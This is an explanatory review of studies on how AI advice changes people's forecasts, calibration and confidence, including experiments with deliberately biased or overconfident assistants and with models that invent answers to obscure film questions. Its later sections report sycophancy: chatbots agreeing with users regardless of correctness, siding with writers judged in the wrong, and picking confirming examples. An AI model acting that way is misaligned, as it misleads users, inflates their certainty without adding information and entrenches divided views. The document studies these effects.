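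On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so people who followed it became more accurate. The share on the correct side rose from 63% to 80%, and the ratings moved closer to 0 and 100%. Wu and colleagues did not score calibration, so it is unclear whether certainty rose faster than accuracy. Using an AI that was always right also makes hedging look worse than it is. If the AI had often been wrong, the same hedges would have prevented some mistakes.

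### When the AI's confidence rubs off on its user

An AI's confidence can change how sure people are of their own judgments as well as of the AI's answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was well calibrated, with 80% accuracy and average confidence of 80.4%. Working alone, the participants were right about 64% of the time.

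During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own predictions moved toward the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone, but their accuracy didn't change. A person who is right 64% of the time and adopts 80% confidence is overconfident by 16 points. Of the 270 participants, 201 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and those in this group whose confidence was closest to the AI's were the worst calibrated. Among the 25 who were more confident than the AI, those closer to its confidence were better calibrated.

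No participants worked without the AI for comparison, so practice could explain some of the change in confidence. It can't easily explain all of it, because some people's confidence fell toward the AI's while others' rose toward it.

Matching the AI's confidence is sensible when one also adopts its answer. In the version where the AI gave advice, people's final answers agreed with it 88% of the time, and their average confidence in those answers was within about three points of the AI's. Matching becomes a problem when people carry that confidence over to judgments the AI had no part in. Telling people after each prediction whether they were right weakened the drift toward the AI's confidence, but people who forecast elections or wars rarely get such quick feedback.

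### A badly calibrated display that improved calibration

If people pick up an AI's level of confidence, a cautious AI should make overconfident people more cautious. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this in its cell-image experiment with 300 novices. They first judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each judgment. They then judged 100 more, but saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the true answer. In the last phase they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI, and a better Brier score raised their chance of a bonus.

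The researchers showed three groups predictions from the same classifier, which was right about 94% of the time. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments. The second group saw probabilities recalibrated to match the classifier's accuracy, so more than 80% of the cells had a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

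| Display | Reliability of the display | People's reliability before | People's reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | About the same |
| Category only | No probabilities shown | 0.067 | About the same |

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Only the group that saw the badly calibrated display improved. Their answers became less extreme, with the share that were at most 10% or at least 90% falling from almost half to below 40%. They were still overconfident, but less than before. On the researchers' fitted curve, a judgment of 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about 77%, up from about 68%.

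People apparently learned to be more cautious in general, but not which cells to be unsure about. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, and resolution did not improve clearly more with the cautious display than with the others. After correcting each person's judgments for a general tendency to be too extreme, the researchers found that the judgments had become only slightly more informative. This gain was no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen categories.

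The best signal for a decision can therefore be a poor one for learning. Suppose the recalibrated display gives a cell a 97% chance of being a blast. Someone who must classify that cell now should rely on the 97%. But without the AI, the same person is right only about 72% of the time, so a long run of 97s and 3s is a bad example of how sure to be. A perfect classifier would show only 0% and 100%, which amounts to giving people the answers, and earlier research found that this does not teach calibration. The cautious display worked because the novices started out too extreme, and it might well harm people who were already too cautious.

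The experiment used image classification, not news or forecasts, and the researchers tested people in the same session in which they had seen the AI's predictions. Participants saw a hundred predictions in a row, while someone who asks an assistant about an election usually gets one answer, mostly in words. Even if the effect carried over, the crowd forecast could still get worse, as in the earlier example of two forecasters who became more cautious.

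The researchers want the calibrated probability to remain available, and any softened version meant for teaching to be labelled as softened. They do not suggest that AI systems should secretly understate their confidence.

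## Whether people judge uncertain events better with an AI's help

People who already have a view on something and then ask an AI about it usually end up somewhere between the two. The weight on advice measures how far they move:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a person gives a ceasefire a 40% chance of lasting until March. An AI assistant forecasts 70%, and the person then settles on 55%. The person has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the assistant's forecast, so the weight they gave its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

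In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people played a game in which they ran a city and forecast things like the number of applications to a grant program. They gave the advice an average weight of about 0.4, whether the game attributed it to an AI or a human expert. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts making estimates from tissue samples gave AI advice about half the weight. They moved toward the advice whether or not it would improve their estimates.

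### When taking advice reduces error

Let $M_p$ be the person's average squared error and $M_a$ the adviser's. Let $C$ be the average product of their two errors, which is positive when they tend to be wrong in the same direction. A person who gives the advice a weight of $w$ ends up with an average squared error of

$$(1-w)^2 M_p + w^2 M_a + 2w(1-w)C.$$

For a positive weight, this is lower than $M_p$, the error without advice, when

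$$w < \frac{2(M_p - C)}{M_p + M_a - 2C}.$$

The table shows the final error for a person whose own average squared error is 100, if the two people's errors are unrelated ($C = 0$).

| Weight on advice | Adviser's error is 33 | Adviser's error is 100 | Adviser's error is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 52 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 52 | 124 |
| 1 | 33 | 100 | 300 |

If the adviser is more accurate than the person, any move toward the advice helps on average. A less accurate adviser can still help someone who moves a little, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. With the worst adviser in the table, though, giving the advice a weight above 0.5 makes the person's estimates less accurate. Shared errors don't cancel, so someone who has read the same news as the AI gains less. The formula also works for Brier scores.

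Someone who gives the best adviser a weight of 0.4 cuts their error by more than half, to 41, but copying the advice would have cut it further. Many experiments with AI find the same pattern.

### Forecasting with a good assistant and a biased one

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI improves forecasts of real events. On November 21, 2023, they asked 991 online participants six questions about the end of that year. The answers were quantities, such as a stock index or a number of refugees, so the experiment measured accuracy, not calibration. Participants earned $5 and could win $100 for accurate forecasts.

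Every participant had to use a chatbot at least once. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, then two weeks old, with instructions to work like a superforecaster by starting from similar past cases, weighing the arguments on each side and giving a range. Another group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023.

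People were 24% more accurate than the control group with the superforecasting assistant and 28% more accurate with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, even though the biased one gave worse forecasts on all six questions when the researchers put them to both assistants directly.

Much of the puzzle comes from one question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network. Many people were wrong by several orders of magnitude, and some had apparently given Bitcoin's price instead. The biased assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the gain was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the biased one. This result makes more sense, but it is more tentative because Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave the question out.

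The results for individual questions suggest how the assistants helped. The table gives people's error on each question in standard deviations of the control group's errors on that question.

| Question | Control group's error | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Its users' error | Biased assistant's own forecast | Its users' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 6% too low | 0.66 | 13% too high | 0.41 |
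| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 20% too high | 0.34 | 471% too high | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 49% too low | 2.10 | 57% too high | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 4% too low | 0.15 | 46% too high | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in a month | 0.68 | 55% too low | 0.30 | 322% too high | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 0.67 | 15% too low | 0.54 | 70% too high | 0.78 |

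Much of the benefit probably came from getting a number of roughly the right size. Someone who doesn't know how many commercial flights operate in a day can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and even a forecast that is 46% too high prevents that kind of mistake. When the biased assistant was wildly wrong about refugees, its users did hardly better than the control group, and on the exchange rate they did worse.

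Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

The researchers had also expected people with the same assistant to make similar forecasts, which would make the crowd less accurate. They tested this by measuring the accuracy of each group's median forecast and did not report how much the forecasts varied.

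| Average error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

They concluded that AI help did not consistently harm the crowd forecast. That is fair, but in the last row, which excludes the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant nearly doubled the crowd's error while making the average individual more accurate. The superforecasting assistant did not harm the crowd forecast in this way.

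People in the experiment gave no first estimate, so nobody can calculate how much weight they gave the advice. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the weak chatbot could have made the control group's judgments worse, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

### A later test on prediction-market questions

AI forecasting has improved much since 2023, but few studies have tested how newer models affect the forecasts of people who use them. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) ran a pilot with 77 people on 30 live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three but entered their own probabilities. Some teams had access to one of four AI models, which ranged from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro.

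| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of the four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

People who had AI averaged a Brier score of about 0.136, only slightly better than without it, so they missed out on most of the models' advantage. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, apparently because they took the AI's output as support for what they already thought.

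Ming sorted people into these groups afterward, based on how they had worked. Good forecasters may simply be more likely to reason through a question, with or without an AI, and groups of nine are too small to settle this. Those who reasoned with the AI scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives.

A separate group of 30 used a model that asked questions but gave no answers. The people Ming classed as likely copiers scored 0.149 with it, about the same as people without AI. That fits the simpler explanation of the 2023 experiment, that most of the benefit comes from the number itself.

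### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

AI advice made forecasts worse in an experiment with about 300 managers and executives (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, *Harvard Business Review*). Each participant looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, and everyone forecast again.

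According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while people in the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while those of the discussion groups were more accurate.

The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. This is weak evidence, since anyone who copies a price from ChatGPT may copy the decimals too. A better test would have been to ask people for a range and check how often the actual price fell inside it.

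The bigger problem is that hundreds of people forecast a single outcome. If Nvidia's shares had risen more that month, the same optimism would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic, but much weaker evidence that it generally makes forecasts worse.

Still, the optimism may reflect a consistent bias in language models. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that the models' forecasts extended recent trends, even though individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. The version of ChatGPT the executives used had no live market data to correct such a bias.

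### More accurate than before, less accurate than the AI

Questions with known answers make it easier to compare people with their adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (July 2025) did this in *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people can check AI systems' answers. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. People gave a probability, talked with GPT-3.5, and then gave another probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

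With the AI's help, the probability people gave to the correct answer rose from 52% to 75%. The share of cases in which they gave the correct answer a probability above 50% rose from 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always accepting its first answer.

People were also a little too sure of the model overall. After the conversation, they gave its answer a probability of about 0.81, although it was right only 75% of the time. They still sometimes rejected its answer when it was right.

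People could partly tell when the model was wrong, and moved about half as far toward a wrong answer as toward a right one, measured in log-odds. Some of this was luck, because in 20 of the 72 conversations where people got the answer right despite the model's wrong first answer, the model switched to the correct answer while talking to them.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They became more skeptical of the model, which was usually right. They did better on the questions it got wrong, but their Brier scores were worse overall.

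Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers 48 such questions with answers from GPT-4, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. The freelancers were right about 74% of the time. As they researched, they became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Ten people who did the research without AI were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 people with AI, and two scored lower than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to be sure, but AI advice may have helped the weaker researchers while lowering the scores of the best.

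In both experiments, people had to give an answer or a probability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who are allowed to say "I don't know" do so far less often when they have AI advice.

A much larger analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, mostly about known facts such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. People lost the AI's advantage when they disagreed with it. They switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

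The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so people would have been right about 38% of the time if they had never switched to its answer. They switched in some cases and were right about 52% of the time. The advice helped them, but they didn't tell good advice from bad well enough to beat the AI, whose accuracy they would have matched by always switching.

### Why people who know their limits gain most

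If people can't easily judge how accurate an AI is, it helps if they can judge their own accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw the probability given by a well-calibrated AI. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

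People's average accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%, when they had AI help. But 68% of the people with AI help did worse than they would have if they had just followed the AI's advice.

The researchers measured each person's calibration without AI as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. About 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more from the AI. People with low ability but good calibration gained nearly 10 points, while skilled but poorly calibrated people gained the least.

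Overconfidence hurt people most on photographs the AI got right, because they overruled it. Underconfidence hurt them most when the AI was wrong, because they gave up their own correct judgments. Someone who is right only 60% of the time has a good reason to accept advice that is right 75% of the time, but won't see that reason if they believe they are right 80% of the time.

The people with the lowest ability also tended to be the worst calibrated. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. These results may not carry over to news or elections, where feedback is rare. The 2023 forecasting experiment found no difference in how much stronger and weaker forecasters benefited, but it measured their skill with only a few short questions.

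### What explains the opposite results

The accuracy of the adviser explains most of the pattern. In the experiments with photographs, law and medical questions, and prediction markets, the AI alone was more accurate than unaided people, and people improved on average with its help. In the Nvidia experiment, the advice pointed the wrong way and people got worse. Both results follow from the formula for taking advice. More users should therefore benefit as assistants get better at forecasting, though a model that has done well on tournament questions can still be bad at forecasting a stock from its chart.

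The type of question matters partly because it determines what people already know. Both assistants in the 2023 experiment helped people forecast the Dow Jones Transportation Average, so AI can help with forecasts of share prices. But few of those participants would have known the index's level, whereas the executives had just seen Nvidia's price on a chart. The executives already knew roughly how large their answer should be, so ChatGPT mainly added a view on where the price would go next.

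Evidence from businesses is also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a field study in which AI advice improved a bakery's sales forecasts and reduced waste, but also lowered sales. It also covers a retail experiment in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast horizon was short.

The same assistant can look useful or useless depending on the comparison group. Schoenegger and colleagues compared a capable chatbot with a weak one, which favors the capable one. The executives' experiment compared ChatGPT with a discussion among peers, a much harder test because discussion improved forecasts. But the comparison can't explain all of the Nvidia result, because the ChatGPT users also did worse than their own first forecasts. On the law and medical questions, GPT-4's answers look helpful compared with an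 unaided guess, but they added almost nothing for people who were willing to search the web for 20 minutes.

Making a first estimate doesn't explain why some results were good and others bad. Both the executives and Recchia and colleagues' participants made one, but the executives got worse and the participants got better. A first estimate may still reduce both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice, since someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it. None of the forecasting experiments randomly assigned some people to write down a first estimate and others not to, so the size of this effect is unknown. Most people who ask a chatbot about the future presumably don't write down an estimate first.

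A person's first judgment can be valuable if someone else uses it. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. The procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people changed their own minds after seeing the AI's advice.

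## Why confidence can rise when accuracy does not

Most of the experiments described so far required people to give an answer or a probability. In ordinary life, someone who has no idea whether a ceasefire will last can say so. AI assistants can make people less likely to admit they don't know, because they answer almost any question. They can also agree too readily with people who already have a view. In both cases people may become more confident without becoming more accurate, but the two causes have different effects on how much people disagree.

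### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could skip any question. Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

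The researchers chose these questions because the model nearly always got them wrong. Such details rarely appear in online text, so a model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. In the later ones, they saw its saved answers, which in the last experiment appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results. The table covers the groups that earned nothing extra for accuracy.

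| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2. Saved AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3. Saved answers, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 4. Saved answers, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 5. AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

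Across the last three experiments, the share of correct answers was about 27% without AI and 9% with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given.

The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, people's average confidence was 30, close to the 28% they got right. With AI, it was 76, although they got only 10% right. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy is only a rough test of calibration, but a gap of 66 points is large.

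These numbers don't measure the average effect of AI advice on accuracy, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that the AI would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly, though all three were wrong about the car a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. If an assistant were nearly always right, it would be sensible for people using it to stop answering "I don't know", and 76% confidence might even be too low. Nobody has tested whether abstention falls as much when the advice is usually correct.

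Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that, because the advice was wrong, the fall can't reflect sensible delegation. Participants couldn't know that the questions were traps, and chat assistants answer most ordinary questions well. But participants apparently didn't realize that a language model may be unreliable on obscure visual details.

Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering paid off on average only if they had a better than even chance of being right. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People also consulted the AI less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In the experiment with confidence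 ratings, the incentives barely reduced the confidence of people with AI, from 76 to 74. These people lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about one cent for people without AI.

That experiment also had by far the fewest "I don't know" answers when people answered without AI. The researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess. If so, surveys that require a percentage from everyone will miss part of this effect, because they push people to answer whether or not they have asked an AI.

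All of these questions had known answers. For a future event, the nearest equivalent of "I don't know" is an estimate close to the base rate. Someone who knows nothing about two candidates might give each a 50% chance, then read an AI's prediction and become 76% sure that one of them will win. If such predictions came true about three-quarters of the time, the person would be as well calibrated as before and better informed. If they came true only half the time, the person would be overconfident and no better informed.

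### Adopting an answer without checking it

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

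In the first experiment, 238 people could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o and 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

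People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People using the assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, or about 51% overall. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. Accuracy was about 5 points higher with the assistant, but confidence was about 12 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger, at 26 points compared with roughly 20.

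A better assistant would have changed this result. If it is right on a share $r$ of the puzzles, and people use it in the same way, their accuracy in percent is

$$31.5 + 39.5\,r.$$

Suppose confidence stays at 77% whatever the assistant's quality. There is some support for this, since people who were given more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. An assistant that is right about two-thirds of the time then leaves people exactly as overconfident as they were alone. One that is right 90% of the time brings people's accuracy to 67% and halves the gap between confidence and accuracy, to 10 points. Accepting advice uncritically can therefore increase or reduce overconfidence, depending on how accurate the assistant is.

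Shaw and Nave probably overstate how often people surrender. Across their experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. The researchers count all of the 73% as surrender, but the assistant's wrong answer was the one that people find tempting anyway. Someone who had already concluded that the ball costs 10 cents before seeing the AI say the same received false confirmation of their own judgment rather than surrendering it. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage.

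Confidence can also rise on tasks with no single right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their first study, 200 people chose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4. Those who were less confident in themselves and more confident in AI tended to choose to see it. Because confidence was related to who saw the plan, it was hard to tell whether the plan also changed confidence. In a second study, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's plan or not. Seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI and in their own planning.

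The researchers removed one key step from each AI plan. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. The study can't measure calibration because a plan has no probability to score. But it suggests that people partly judge their own work by how complete it looks, and that an AI can make an incomplete plan look complete.

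### Why agreement may carry no information

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with what the user already seems to believe. It can make even a careful reasoner overconfident.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that house prices will fall next year. They tell an assistant, which agrees. By Bayes' rule, the effect on the person's odds should depend on how often the assistant agrees with correct views and how often with wrong ones:

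$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{assistant agrees} \mid \text{view is right})}{P(\text{assistant agrees} \mid \text{view is wrong})}$$

The person assumes that the assistant agrees with 80% of correct views and 40% of wrong ones. Agreement is then twice as likely if the person's view is correct, so it doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3 and raises the person's confidence from 60% to 75%. If the person asks again in a new conversation, gets the same reply and treats it as new evidence, confidence rises to 86%. A third agreement raises it to 92%.

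But suppose the assistant agrees with every user, right or wrong. The true ratio is 1, and the person should have stayed at 60%.

| | Stated probability | Share that comes true | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| After one agreement | 75% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| After two agreements | 86% | 60% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| After three agreements | 92% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.34 |

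The table assumes that many people hold views like this one and that 60% of those views turn out right. Nothing these people learn from the assistant helps them tell the right views from the wrong ones, so the whole change is a loss of calibration.

Real assistants do sometimes disagree. If one agrees with 95% of correct views and 80% of wrong ones, its agreement should move the person only from 60% to 64%. Its disagreement would be much more informative and should move them down to 27%. (Even an honest assistant's second and third replies would add little, because the same model would be drawing on much the same information.)

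Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze a subtler case, in which the assistant offers examples. Every example may be true, but the assistant picks it because it fits the user's hypothesis. A user who takes the examples for a fair sample will grow more confident with each one. Let $h$ be a hypothesis, $d_0$ the evidence a user starts with, and $d_1$ the assistant's example. If users state each hypothesis as often as their evidence supports it, then on average

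$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

Each user becomes more certain of whichever hypothesis they typed in, while the average belief across many users stays the same. A survey that reported only the average would show no change.

The user's only error in this model is a false assumption about where the examples come from. The user has no wish to be right and no bias toward confirming evidence. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which a perfectly rational user brings an agreeable AI a hunch, then bolder versions of it, and gradually becomes falsely certain.

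### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction by having 557 people play a game where they had to find a hidden rule. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. People often guess something narrower, such as "increases by two", and a sequence like 8-10-12 doesn't reveal the mistake because it fits both rules. A sequence like 2-8-14 would, because its numbers are all even but don't increase by two.

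| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm guesses. Only 6% of its users found the rule, yet their confidence rose. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often but lost most of their confidence. That loss was appropriate because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

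The comparison is imperfect. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could also be due to chance (p = 0.14), although the difference in confidence could not.

The other main experiments concern opinions and moral judgments, where researchers can measure certainty but not calibration. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led more people to rate themselves better than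 average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In these experiments, validation made the conversations enjoyable, but a one-sided selection of facts made users more extreme and more certain. This fits the number game, where a chatbot could raise confidence just by choosing convenient examples. An assistant that stopped praising its users but still gave them only facts that support their views would probably make them about as certain.

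In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every selected post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right", on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a critical one. The differences were larger, at 1.5 and 2 points, when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

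Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure. They had considered a neutral version, but people often took its replies as approval. That would be a problem for real assistants too, because a reply meant to be neutral may still leave the user more certain.

A follow-up by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, does include a neutral comparison. In five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks, the researchers compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with one that gave several perspectives without taking a side. Two of the studies also included a chatbot that argued back. The results concern people's close relationships, so they do not yet show whether weeks of agreement make people more certain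 of their beliefs.

Users tend to like agreeable chatbots and to overlook their bias. In the political experiments, people preferred agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the ones that challenged them as highly biased. In the experiments on conflicts, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Both results fit the Bayesian example, in which agreement raises confidence only because the user believes the assistant would disagree with a wrong view.

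### Opposite effects on disagreement

When many people without a view of their own get the same answer from an AI, their beliefs become more alike. In the film experiments, most people without AI either said "I don't know" or gave an answer of their own, while people with AI saw one of three saved answers to each question. The researchers didn't measure how similar the final answers were, but people who followed the AI could give at most three different answers to each question between them.

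Sycophancy has the opposite effect. Suppose half of a population thinks there is a 60% chance that house prices will fall, and the other half thinks there is a 40% chance. Each person's assistant agrees with them three times, and they treat each agreement as evidence, as in the example above. The first half moves to 92% and the second to 8%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 85, but the average forecast is still 50%.

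The average stays the same only because the halves are equal in size. If 70% of the population starts at 60% and the rest at 40%, the average rises from 54% to 67%. The assistants have exaggerated the public's existing lean without adding any information.

The effect of AI advice on people's beliefs may depend on how they ask for it. "Will house prices fall next year?" gives the assistant little to agree with, so many users will get similar answers. "I think house prices are about to fall, don't you?" invites agreement. Undecided people are more likely to ask the first kind of question, and people with strong opinions the second. The same assistant could therefore make the beliefs of undecided people more alike while driving those of committed people further apart. *AI Pandering*, a study of ChatGPT and Grok, is about the second possibility, that chatbots give different users diverging pictures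 of political reality through conversation.

A measure of homogenization could miss both effects if they happened at once, because the spread of beliefs might hardly change even as people on all sides became more overconfident.

### Whether practice, feedback or warnings help

The best evidence on feedback comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. Some earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, while the others got neither the payments nor the feedback.

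| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42% | 64% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 69% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when people consulted the AI | 20% | 42% |

Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, and people still followed right advice. They became better at the puzzles in general, though, and wrong advice still dragged them well below what they could do alone. It cost them about 12 points without payment and feedback and about 19 points with them. (The figures without AI come from one puzzle per person, so the second gap may not really be larger.)

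Confidence rose less than accuracy, averaging 82% on puzzles where the AI was available and 78% where it wasn't. It was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and payment and feedback did not reliably change it. People were still more often right when they were more confident.

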